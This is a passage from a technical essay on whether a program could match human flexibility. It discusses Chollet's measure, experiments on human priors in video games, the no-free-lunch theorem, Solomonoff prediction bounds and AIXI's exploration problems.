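All three quantities in the fraction are relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system receives during practice and has not yet absorbed. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program still missing given both the starting state and the shortest of the programs that did best during practice.

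Suppose the shortest adequate program for a game takes 1,000 bits, and three systems reach the same skill, so a test of skill alone would rank them equally. A newcomer starts with 100 of these bits and gets the other 900 from practice. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.5, so its fraction is $0.5/(0.1+0.9)=0.5$. A specialist starts with 700 bits and needs 300 more. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.2 because so much is built in, and its fraction is also 0.2. A slow learner starts like the newcomer but has to see information repeatedly, which doubles its experience to 1.8 and lowers its fraction to about 0.26.

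Generalisation difficulty is also a problem for the preference for short programs, because the shortest program that fits past data can fail on new data. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a program must be longer to prepare for an uncertain future. Solomonoff induction is less exposed to this problem than a learner that keeps only the shortest rule, because it retains every hypothesis that fits.

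For Chollet, a task is new to the extent that neither the system nor its developers had the solution in advance. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that efficient skill acquisition is all we mean by intelligence, though it accepts it as one sign. That doubt matters less here, because flexibility in an unfamiliar environment is close to what Chollet describes. The larger problem is that his quantities, like universal intelligence, depend on shortest programs that nobody can compute.

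### Comparison with first-time players

A cruder measure, which doesn't require description lengths, is the number of actions a typical person needs to finish a game on first playing it, divided by the number the program needs. A result of 1 or more means that the program learned at least as efficiently as the person. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests AI systems on unfamiliar games, also measures them against people. The game has to be new to the players, the program and its developers, although all of them may know other games.

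*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how this measure can mislead. Forty people played a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. They weren't told the goal or even which figure they controlled. On average they finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. A learning program with a built-in drive to explore needed about 4 million, so its score is 0.08 per cent.

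The researchers then redrew the same game with meaningless textures and gave it to forty other people. These players could not tell from the pictures what to do, so they needed more inputs, about 6,500, while the program still needed about 4 million. The program's score therefore doubled to 0.16 per cent, although it had learned no faster.

None of the three measures penalizes an agent for using more computation. Legg and Hutter left out such a penalty deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's formula has no term for computation, and a program's action count is the same whether it computes for an hour before each move or makes the same moves at once.

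In the talk *Humans*, the psychologist Griffiths (2019) defends a standard of rationality that takes computation into account. He holds that a rational agent uses the algorithm that best balances the expected value of its actions against the computation needed to choose them. For instance, people overestimate the danger of sharks, but Griffiths argues that thinking of extreme outcomes more often than they happen is a good way to reach safe decisions after considering only a few possibilities. He also suggests that human generality comes partly from having to manage scarce mental resources across many kinds of problem.

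For the existence claim, capping computation is simpler than penalizing its use. The program gets $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and the same playing time as the person. If a person finishes a game in 108 seconds, the program may use about $10^{17}$ FLOP in total, allocated in any way.

### How much people already know

After the redrawn robot game, Dubey and colleagues ran a larger experiment to find out which kinds of knowledge make people fast. They built a bigger game with platforms, ladders, spikes and a pink enemy, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door. They made different versions of this game, all with the same layout, rewards and shortest route to the door. For each version they recruited 120 people online, none of whom had played another version. The players knew only that they should finish as quickly as possible.

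| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
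| The same filled space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. Performance fell much more when players could no longer tell where the objects were or which things were alike. Knowing what a key is for also helped. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when the objects were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

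The altered pictures might have been harder to process, so the researchers ran their learning program on altered versions of the smaller game. It learned about as fast as on the original when objects were unrecognisable, decoys were added, or platforms were disguised. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its type of neural network, which is built on the assumption that similar-looking patches mean similar things. The results support their explanation that people slowed down because they had lost useful knowledge. But the check is indirect, because the large game was too hard for the learning programs of the time.

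People took eleven times as long without the visual clues, but they did finish, so most of what we call flexibility could still be something other than knowledge of objects. Yet they could still use a good deal of what they knew, because things still fell downwards, the left arrow still moved the figure left, and the players knew that a game has a goal. So many players dropped out that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many said they could solve the game only by memorising it. Every adult has prior knowledge, so nobody has measured how fast an adult would learn without it.

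The experiment also cannot show which of this knowledge is inborn. Dubey and colleagues note that babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The knowledge that appears earliest was also the most useful in the game. Chollet adopts a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and space, but they must learn later what keys and ladders are for.

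Prior knowledge can also slow learning. In another small game by Dubey and colleagues, thirty players saw a robot and a princess and walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. The empty space around them held hidden rewards, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much as the players did. Human flexibility therefore depends on the environment roughly matching human expectations.

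Later programs have learned new games quickly with the help of similar expectations. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described EMPA, which represents possible game rules as short programs about objects, agents and their interactions. It updates the probabilities of these rules as it plays and uses the likely ones to plan. EMPA came close to human learning speed on 90 simple video games, but it receives a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and its language for rules suits the kind of game the researchers tested it on. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind used training to give an agent its expectations. The agent practised on an enormous range of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, then adapted to new tasks there about as fast as people did. Both programs relied on extensive preparation, which came from programmers in EMPA's case and from training in DeepMind's.

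### Is human intelligence general at all?

If people learn fast because their expectations suit their world, calling their intelligence general may be a mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves.

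Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it has to learn. But he argued that brains are general in the sense that they are approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all than that they play it imperfectly.

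Hassabis and LeCun hardly disagree about what people can do. Hassabis is right that a system can be far more general than a chess computer without performing well in every computable environment, and Genewein and colleagues also place human-level AI well short of universal AI on a single scale of intelligence. But Hassabis's argument from Turing machines does not support the existence claim. Any laptop with enough memory is a universal computer, however slowly it learns a game. The existence claim concerns a program with a fixed computing budget and a few minutes, and the argument's condition of "enough time and memory" removes those limits. LeCun's examples show that people fail at many tasks, but they give no reason to doubt that a program could match people at the tasks they can do.

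#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides of the dispute appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns a search algorithm that examines the values of an unknown function f one point at a time. There are finitely many points and possible values, and the algorithm never examines a point twice. Let $d_m^y$ be the list of values that it has found after m steps. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

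$$\sum_f P(d_m^y\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m^y\mid f,m,a_2)$$

The sum includes every possible function once. Both algorithms therefore have the same average on any measure of success that depends only on the values found, such as the highest value so far. This means that random search does as well, on average, as the most ingenious method.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box holds a prize or nothing, which allows eight arrangements. Suppose the first two boxes both contain prizes. Two of the eight arrangements fit this, one with a prize in the third box and one without, so with equal weights the chance of a third prize is one half. It would also be one half if the first two boxes were empty. Opening boxes therefore gives the searcher no information about the next one, and a clever rule for choosing boxes has no advantage. The same happens with larger functions, because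 an average that counts all of them equally is made up almost entirely of patternless ones, like records of coin tosses that no short program can print.

Now let the two simplest arrangements, all full and all empty, have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each. After two prizes, the chance of a third is

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=\frac34$$

A searcher who expects patterns to continue now has an advantage. Tor Lattimore and Hutter replied this way in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), replacing the equal average with one that gives simpler problems more weight. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, which does not weight environments equally. They accepted that some other theorem might limit every computable agent, but in 2007 they knew of none.

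The reply shows that a general learner can beat random search on average. The mathematics does not settle whether the simplicity weights resemble the mixture of environments that people actually meet. Chollet agrees that weighting all problems equally would not describe our universe, but he concludes from the theorem that learning requires assumptions and that people learn efficiently because of the ones they are born with.

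#### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months after the exchange, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that researchers should give up generality as a goal. They propose a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

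They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not apply to it. They then restate the theorem as the claim that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That is a different argument, and it assumes that every task needs its own share, though one method of learning can serve many tasks. Their point that planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes intractable in the worst case is a more serious objection for a brain-sized program. But people cannot handle those worst cases either, so a program can match people without solving them.

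Goldfeder and colleagues, like Chollet, measure speed of adaptation, which is sensible. But their standard as a whole is too demanding for the existence claim, which requires only that a program match people. It also doesn't account for what the system knew beforehand, so a program that had practised on nearly identical tasks would count as a fast learner. They also don't define which tasks are useful.

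### The standard for the existence claim

The existence claim should be tested only in environments that people can handle. A program matches human flexibility if it reaches the level of a typical first-time player in nearly all such environments, using no more actions or time than the player needs and staying within the running budget. The standard covers nearly all environments because a good average can hide complete failure in some of them. Any reported result also has to state what the program knew at the start. Redrawn versions of a game, like those of Dubey and colleagues, help by showing how much a person's or program's performance depends on recognising keys and ladders.

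The program also has to be chosen before the test environments. For any finite list of test games, some program contains a good solution to each, so the existence claim would be trivially true if the program could be chosen after seeing the list. The environments then have to be drawn from a range so large that no program within the memory limit could store an answer for each.

Under the existence claim, the program can start with everything an adult knows, except knowledge of the test environments. Under the generality claim, it can start with only a little knowledge of the world, perhaps as much as a newborn has. But a newborn cannot play a video game, and needs years of experience to become the adult who finishes one in two minutes. A program that starts with as little knowledge should get comparable experience before the test, and the comparison should count that experience for both the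 program and the human.

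## What universal induction guarantees about prediction

A program with little built-in knowledge has to learn from data what a person already knows. The generality claim is therefore more plausible if the program makes few mistakes while it catches up. Solomonoff's theory puts a limit on the number of mistakes for a learner that only predicts and has unlimited computation. This learner watches a sequence of bits and, before seeing each bit, gives the probability that it will be a 1.

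### Dominance

The universal prior $\xi$ adds up the predictions of all computable hypotheses, each multiplied by its weight. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For every computable source μ and every string x,

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

The universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a source gives it, a property called dominance. If the source takes 10 bits to describe, that fraction is 1/1,024, however long the string is. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes dominance as the central ingredient in the proof that the universal predictions approach the true probabilities.

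The consequences are easiest to see in terms of log loss, a penalty for each prediction. The loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that then occurred. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and certainty costs nothing if it is right. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to $-\log_2\xi(x)$. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

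$$-\log_2\xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

The left side is the universal predictor's total loss, and $-\log_2\mu(x)$ is the loss of a predictor that knew the source from the start. Not knowing the source adds at most K(μ) bits to the total loss. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the theory, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) points out that this bound holds for every sequence, not just on average.

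The lamp with three possible rules shows how the loss arises. The true rule was the longest, and it started with a probability of about one in $2^{15}$, or 0.003 per cent. The learner loses 5 bits at the fourth press, when it gives darkness a probability of 3 per cent, and 10 bits at the twenty-first, when it gives darkness about 0.1 per cent. It loses nothing at any other press, so its total loss is 15 bits however many presses follow.

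### Solomonoff's error bound

Many sources involve chance, and then even a predictor that knows the source will often be surprised. It makes more sense to compare probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given all the earlier bits, and let $q_t$ be the universal predictor's probability. Solomonoff's theorem limits the total squared difference:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(q_t-p_t)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)\ \approx\ 0.35\,K(\mu)$$

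The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the sequences that the source might produce. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* dates his first estimate of this kind to 14 years after his original paper of 1964. The proof takes four steps:

1. By dominance, $\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every string x.
2. The probability of a string is a product of one factor per bit, so this logarithm is a sum of one term per bit.
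3. Averaged over what the source might produce, the term for bit t is $d_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities. It is the average extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities, in natural units instead of bits.
4. Pinsker's inequality states that $d_t\ge 2(q_t-p_t)^2$ when there are two possible symbols. Adding over all bits and dividing by two gives the theorem.

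For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.6, $d_t$ is 0.0204 and $2(q_t-p_t)^2$ is 0.02. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give a limit twice as large in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* because they count the squared error for both possible next bits. They also add a constant that comes from technical details in the prior's definition. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the results to any finite alphabet, such as letters or the colours of a pixel.

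For a source with a description of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. The prediction can therefore be off by 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01) at most about 35,000 times on average.

If the 1,000-bit source is deterministic, log loss gives a simpler limit on wrong predictions. Whenever the predictor gives the wrong bit the higher probability, it gives the right bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of loss. The total loss is at most about 1,000 bits, so the predictor can make at most about 1,000 such mistakes in an infinite sequence. The squared-error theorem would allow nearly 1,400.

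### When the mistakes happen

The theorem limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. A 1,000-bit program could print a billion zeros and then start repeating a complicated 900-bit pattern. The predictor would predict almost perfectly for a billion steps and then have to learn the pattern from scratch.

The predictor also never becomes completely sure that a regularity will continue. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones, the probability of a zero is about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability does not fall steadily as n grows. It is very small after both 982,093 and 1,000,000 ones, but it is higher after 1,000,000 because that number has a shorter description.

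Past data can also make the limit on future errors much tighter. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the errors still to come after n observations, and the main term in their bound is $K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})$, the length of the shortest program that specifies the source given the data so far. Suppose the source repeats one picture that takes a million bits to describe. Before the first copy, the limit is proportional to a million bits. After it, a short program can specify the source by copying the picture from the data, so few errors remain.

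The same holds for a predictor that has watched many video games before it sees a new one. Its errors come only from the part of the new game that it cannot reconstruct from its experience. It makes almost no errors in learning that keys open doors, but a rule unlike any it has seen leads to as many errors as a beginner would make.

### Comparison with a person

The log-loss inequality doesn't require that μ actually produced the data. We can replace μ with any computable method of prediction, and its description length then limits how much better it can do than the universal predictor. If human prediction is computable, this includes people:

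$$\text{loss of the universal predictor}\ \le\ \text{loss of the person}+K(\text{the person's predictor})$$

This comparison requires only the person to be computable, whereas the argument from universal induction requires our world to be. If some part of the world follows no computable rule, a computable person cannot predict it systematically either, and the inequality still holds.

To use the inequality, we have to treat the person as a source of probabilities. In 1951, Claude Shannon showed how to estimate human log loss by having people guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he concluded that English has between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter for a reader who knows the preceding 100 letters.

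The genome gives a rough limit on the description length of a newborn's predictor, including its way of learning. Its roughly 3.1 billion base pairs hold 6.2 billion bits. An 80-year life has about 2.5 billion seconds, so the average is

$$\frac{6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{s}}\approx2.5\ \text{bits per second}$$

If the universal predictor received everything that a person's senses receive from birth, its prediction loss, averaged over the person's life, would exceed the person's by at most about 2.5 bits per second. By comparison, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that one human retina sends the brain about ten million bits per second.

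The newborn's true description length is probably much smaller than 6.2 billion bits, because the genome is unlikely to be the shortest description. It contains long repetitive stretches that a shorter program could generate, and it also specifies body parts other than the brain, such as the liver. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that only 8.2 per cent of the human genome is functional. Counting only that part would reduce the figure to about 500 million bits. However, a genome does not grow into a brain by itself, so a complete description also needs the laws of chemistry and the starting state of the egg cell. These probably add little, since the laws are compact and cells with nearly the same genome built the egg, but nobody has measured how much.

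Data can shrink the constant further. Newborns have evolved to expect, for instance, that objects move as connected wholes, and hours of video show the same regularity. If the universal predictor processes the video before the comparison begins, the constant is roughly the length of the shortest description of the newborn given the video.

An adult's predictor has a longer description because it includes what the person has learned. Much of what the synapses store may be redundant or irrelevant to prediction, so the synapse figures below are also upper limits.

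| What the predictor must make up for | Bits | Average over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Functional part of the genome | $5\times10^{8}$ | 0.2 bits per second |
| Whole genome | $6.2\times10^{9}$ | 2.5 bits per second |
| Adult's synapses, low count | $5\times10^{14}$ | 200,000 bits per second |
| Adult's synapses, high count | $5\times10^{15}$ | 2,000,000 bits per second |

Which row applies depends on when the comparison starts. If the universal predictor shares the person's experience from birth, the genome is enough, because the newborn's method of learning and the shared data together account for the adult. If the comparison starts when the person is thirty and the predictor has seen none of the earlier data, it also has to make up for what the person learned in those thirty years.

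A predictor with a small average loss can still be at a serious disadvantage. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss is spread evenly over a life, so most of it may occur in childhood or whenever something new happens. Log loss also counts every bit equally, so a forager who predicts the colour of every leaf but not which berries are poisonous loses very few bits.

### The choice of universal computer

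These description lengths depend on which universal computer defines K, but switching to another adds at most the length of an interpreter for the first one's programs. For ordinary programming languages, such an interpreter is short compared with a genome. A small language's interpreter fits easily into a million bits, which would add 0.0004 bits per second over 80 years. But for a source that takes only 1,000 bits to describe, the same million bits would make the guarantee a thousand times weaker.

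Stranger computers can change the predictions completely. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a learner that has seen ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a learner based on Python predicts another zero. But the second program is shorter on some universal computers, which Neth calls "gruesome", and a learner based on one of them may predict a one. The name refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and which word is simpler depends on the language.

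Rathmanner and Hutter regard the extreme cases as a "philosophical nuisance". A computer that gives a long, irregular string a one-bit description must have the string built in, and nobody would design such a computer without already knowing the string. They therefore want to restrict the theory to natural computers, which have short interpreters on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that researchers have not agreed on one, and that choosing the most natural reference machine would be circular.

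Sterkenburg thinks the problem is more fundamental. For any two fixed computers, the difference in description length per bit goes to zero as strings get longer. But if we fix the string before choosing the computers, the difference "can be literally anything", and a scientist with one finite set of observations is in this second situation.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theorem justifies a preference for simplicity. The proof requires only that each hypothesis have some positive weight w(μ), so it works with any other positive weights if $-\log_2 w(\mu)$ replaces K(μ). In the lamp example, we could give the longest rule the largest weight and the shortest rule the smallest. The learner would then lose 15 bits if the lamp always lit, and almost nothing if the longest rule were true. This learner prefers complicated rules, but its guarantee has the same form. Sterkenburg concludes that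 dominance explains the predictor's success and that it is unclear what Ockham's razor adds.

This objection has a partial answer. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so no prior can give a large weight to every hypothesis. For any other computable set of weights w, a program can use w to encode hypotheses, giving short codes to those with large weights. The universal prior therefore needs at most about K(w) more bits than w on any source. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly write that other reasonable priors give about the same bounds or weaker ones. This is a good reason to use the universal prior when we don't know which weights suit the world. Still, it does not show that simple hypotheses are more often true, and K(w) depends on the choice of computer.

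### How long the constant matters

Defenders of the theory reply that enough data outweighs any constant. They rely on a result, explained by Neth, that the predictions based on any two universal computers converge with probability one as the data grow. On some sequences the predictions do not converge, but both predictors assign the set of all such sequences a probability of zero. The result concerns only the limit, and Neth notes that it does not help in the short run. For example, it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after finitely many green ones.

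With finite data, the time needed to make up for the constant is roughly the constant divided by the rate at which the data favour the better predictor. Making up for 6.2 billion bits takes almost 200 years at one bit per second, and about ten minutes at the retina's rate of ten million bits per second. The rate for a child must be far below the retina's, because most of what the eye sends at one moment is predictable from the moment before.

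The universal predictor's loss is also limited by the description length of the environment, which for a simple game is much smaller than that of a person. Early cartridges for the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, held up to 4 kilobytes, or about 33,000 bits. Two minutes of play at 60 frames per second, with 160 by 192 pixels per frame, contain 221 million pixels. If a description of the cartridge and console together takes 500,000 bits, a universal predictor that also sees the button presses would guess at most about 500,000 of these pixels wrongly, or one in 440. Once it has learned how the console works, it would make at most about 33,000 further mistakes on a new cartridge.

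This is a strong guarantee for a learner that starts with no knowledge of games, consoles or pictures, but it may be too weak to ensure that the learner matches a person within those two minutes. The half-million errors may include every pixel that shows what a key does or where an enemy will go next. A person who recognises the key and the enemy avoids many of these errors at once. In more complicated environments, such as a conversation or a walk through a town, a complete description of the surroundings would be enormous, so the comparison with a person gives the better limit.

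### The price of missing knowledge

The theorem limits how much worse a universal predictor does when it must learn from data what another predictor already knows. If it lacks k bits of relevant knowledge, its total loss is at most about k bits higher. No predictor that lacks the same knowledge can do much better on average. Suppose there are $2^k$ equally likely deterministic worlds, each producing a different sequence. A predictor's probabilities for these sequences cannot add up to more than 1, so its total loss, averaged over the worlds, is at least k bits.

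This supports the generality claim by ruling out, at least for prediction, the objection that a learner without human expectations must stay behind people forever. The handicap has a fixed size, and for a newborn's knowledge it is no larger than the genome.

This guarantee assumes unlimited computation. Hutter made the same assumption when he wrote in 2003 that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution. Sterkenburg draws the opposite conclusion because he requires a prediction method to be computable, and no computable predictor can be universal in this sense. A computable approximation may also lose the guarantee. The universal predictor needs so little data because it compares every program with every observation, including all $2^{1{,}000}$ strings of 1,000 bits that might be the right program. A program with a brain's computing budget can try only a tiny fraction of them,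 so it may miss a regularity even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

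## Why the guarantees weaken when the agent must act

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so each observation tests all of its hypotheses at once. An agent sees only what follows from the action it chose, and it may learn nothing about the actions it passed over. Unlimited computation does not remove this difference. In prediction, each missing bit of knowledge adds about one bit of loss, but there is no equally strong guarantee for action.

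### A combination lock

Consider a lock that opens with one secret code of n binary digits. An agent enters one code per second and gets a reward only when the lock opens. Each failure rules out a single code, so if all codes are equally likely, the search takes about $2^{n-1}$ tries on average. For 40 digits, this is

$$2^{39}\ \text{seconds}\approx5.5\times10^{11}\ \text{seconds}\approx17{,}000\ \text{years}$$

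Yet the lock has a short description, made up of the 40-bit secret code and a small program that compares it with the agent's guess. More computation doesn't help, because nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the codes it hasn't tried.

A predictor that watches the same search does very well. Suppose it knows everything about the lock except the code. There are $2^{40}$ codes, so each try has one chance in $2^{40}$ of being the one that opens the lock. The predictor's total log loss is therefore 40 bits, however long the search takes. It predicts that the lock will stay shut and is right almost every time. The guarantee for prediction holds in full even though the agent gets no reward for 17,000 years.

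A person who can only try codes is no faster. People open such locks by asking the owner, finding a note, or guessing that the owner chose a memorable date. If the code stands for a date in the last hundred years, only about 36,500 codes remain, and the average search takes five hours. A program could use the same knowledge. A lock without such clues is also no evidence against the existence claim, which covers only environments that people can handle.

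It is more of a problem for the generality claim, because a learner who knows little about the world may have to search where a person sees an obvious move. Imagine a game with four buttons whose only reward comes after the right 20 presses in a row. There are $4^{20}=2^{40}$ possible sequences, as many as there are codes for the lock. A player who recognises a key and a door on the screen hardly needs to search, but a newcomer can see what each press does without knowing which changes lead towards the reward.

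### One environment among many

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag proved a general result of this kind in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their agent knows that its environment is one of N candidates, which may be of any kind. They count the steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best it could achieve from that point. The sample complexity is an upper bound on this count that holds with high probability, whichever candidate is the true environment.

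Their algorithm keeps a list of environments that are still plausible and looks for a policy about whose reward two of them disagree strongly. If the disagreement is large, the agent follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it gets with both forecasts. It drops an environment from the list once the accumulated error in its forecasts is too large to be chance. When the remaining environments roughly agree, the agent can safely act on any of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of poor steps is at most of the order of

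$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For fixed ε and γ, the count grows roughly in proportion to N.

No algorithm can do much better for every set of candidate environments. The proof uses a set in which the agent chooses among N actions, and a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Trying one action tells the agent almost nothing about the others, and because the rewards are partly random, it must try each action many times.

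Prediction requires far fewer mistakes. If the $N$ candidates are deterministic and the predictor follows the majority of those that still fit the data, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. There are $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, to within a factor of two, which gives the following comparison.

| Longest program | Candidate environments | Mistakes in prediction, at most about | Steps for action in the worst case, of the order of |
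|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | $10^3$ | 10 | $10^3$ |
| 40 bits | $10^{12}$ | 40 | $10^{12}$ |
| 1,000 bits | $10^{301}$ | 1,000 | $10^{301}$ |

The last column is for the hardest possible set of N candidates, but the set of all short programs is nearly as hard because it includes locks. If everything in a lock's program except the code takes 500 bits, the programs of up to 1,000 bits include every lock with a 500-bit code. Opening one takes about $10^{150}$ tries on average. So when an agent must act, each bit of knowledge it lacks can double the time it needs. Lattimore and colleagues note that earlier counter-examples by Lattimore and Hutter also show that no single finite limit holds for all computable environments.

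These are worst cases, and learning can take far fewer steps when the environment has structure. Suppose an environment has a fixed number of states, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If the algorithm treats every possible environment of this kind as a separate candidate, its limit grows exponentially with the number of states. Algorithms designed for such environments need a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the number of states, because a single observation of one state rules out a large share of the candidates.

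People depend on such structure. A player who dies on one spike avoids everything that looks like a spike, and the players studied by Dubey and colleagues did much worse when similar things no longer looked alike. A program could also start out expecting similar things to behave similarly. This expectation requires little knowledge of the world, so it is compatible with the generality claim.

### AIXI is optimal by its own prior

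AIXI earns the highest expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, and Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which it is optimal. But any agent that plans perfectly from a prior is optimal by that prior, even if the prior is foolish.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined and rejected the stronger claims that researchers had made for AIXI. One claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true, but it is also true of every other policy, including never moving. Any policy other than never moving must move at some point, and it does worse than never moving in some computable environment that gives full reward forever to an agent that stays still at that point and nothing to one that moves.

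Another claim relied on Hutter's theorem about agents that approach the best possible performance in every environment in a class. No agent can do this for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem does not apply to that class.

AIXI's main weakness is that it may explore too little. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, proved in 2010 that there are computable environments in which AIXI never approaches the best performance, however long it lives. A small example shows how a sensible decision can have this effect. A left lever always pays 0.5. A right lever either always pays 1, which the agent considers 5 per cent likely, or never pays. The agent looks about ten steps ahead (γ = 0.9). It can pull the right lever once and then keep to the better one, which gives an average discounted reward of

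$$0.05\times1+0.95\times0.9\times0.5=0.4775$$

The left lever gives 0.5, so the agent stays with it. It learns nothing new about the right lever, so its 5 per cent estimate never changes and it keeps making the same choice. If the right lever is in fact better, the agent loses half of the available reward forever. It would have tried the right lever if it had looked more than 19 steps ahead.

The agent's predictions are perfect, because it expects 0.5 at each step and gets it. AIXI likewise learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it can remain wrong about actions it never takes. People make this mistake too, for instance by always eating at the same restaurant. But a person may see somebody else pull the right lever, and so may a program that can watch others.

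### A prior that enforces any policy

The choice of universal computer can make the lack of exploration much worse. Leike and Hutter showed that, for any computable policy π, some universal prior makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected reward from π stays above a tiny threshold. They call this prior dogmatic.

Let π be the policy of doing nothing, and let ξ be the ordinary universal mixture of all computable environments. The construction adds an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent does nothing. As soon as the agent does anything else, ν gives zero reward forever. The new mixture is

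$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment keeps positive weight, so ξ′ is still universal. While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight between them. Their shares stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Take ε = 0.01, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. If the agent acts, it expects no reward from ν and at most 1 from ξ, for a weighted average of at most $0.01/1.01\approx0.0099$. If it expects 0.02 from doing nothing, it does nothing. It may therefore never press a nearby button that would give a reward of 1 every time.

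The same change hardly affects a predictor, because the new mixture gives every sequence at least 1/200 of its old probability. The predictor's total log loss therefore rises by at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. So a bias this small can determine an agent's actions for life, though a predictor would soon overcome it.

The agent is vulnerable because it cares about later rewards. If it earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next reward predicts well, because what it expects to happen later doesn't affect its choices.

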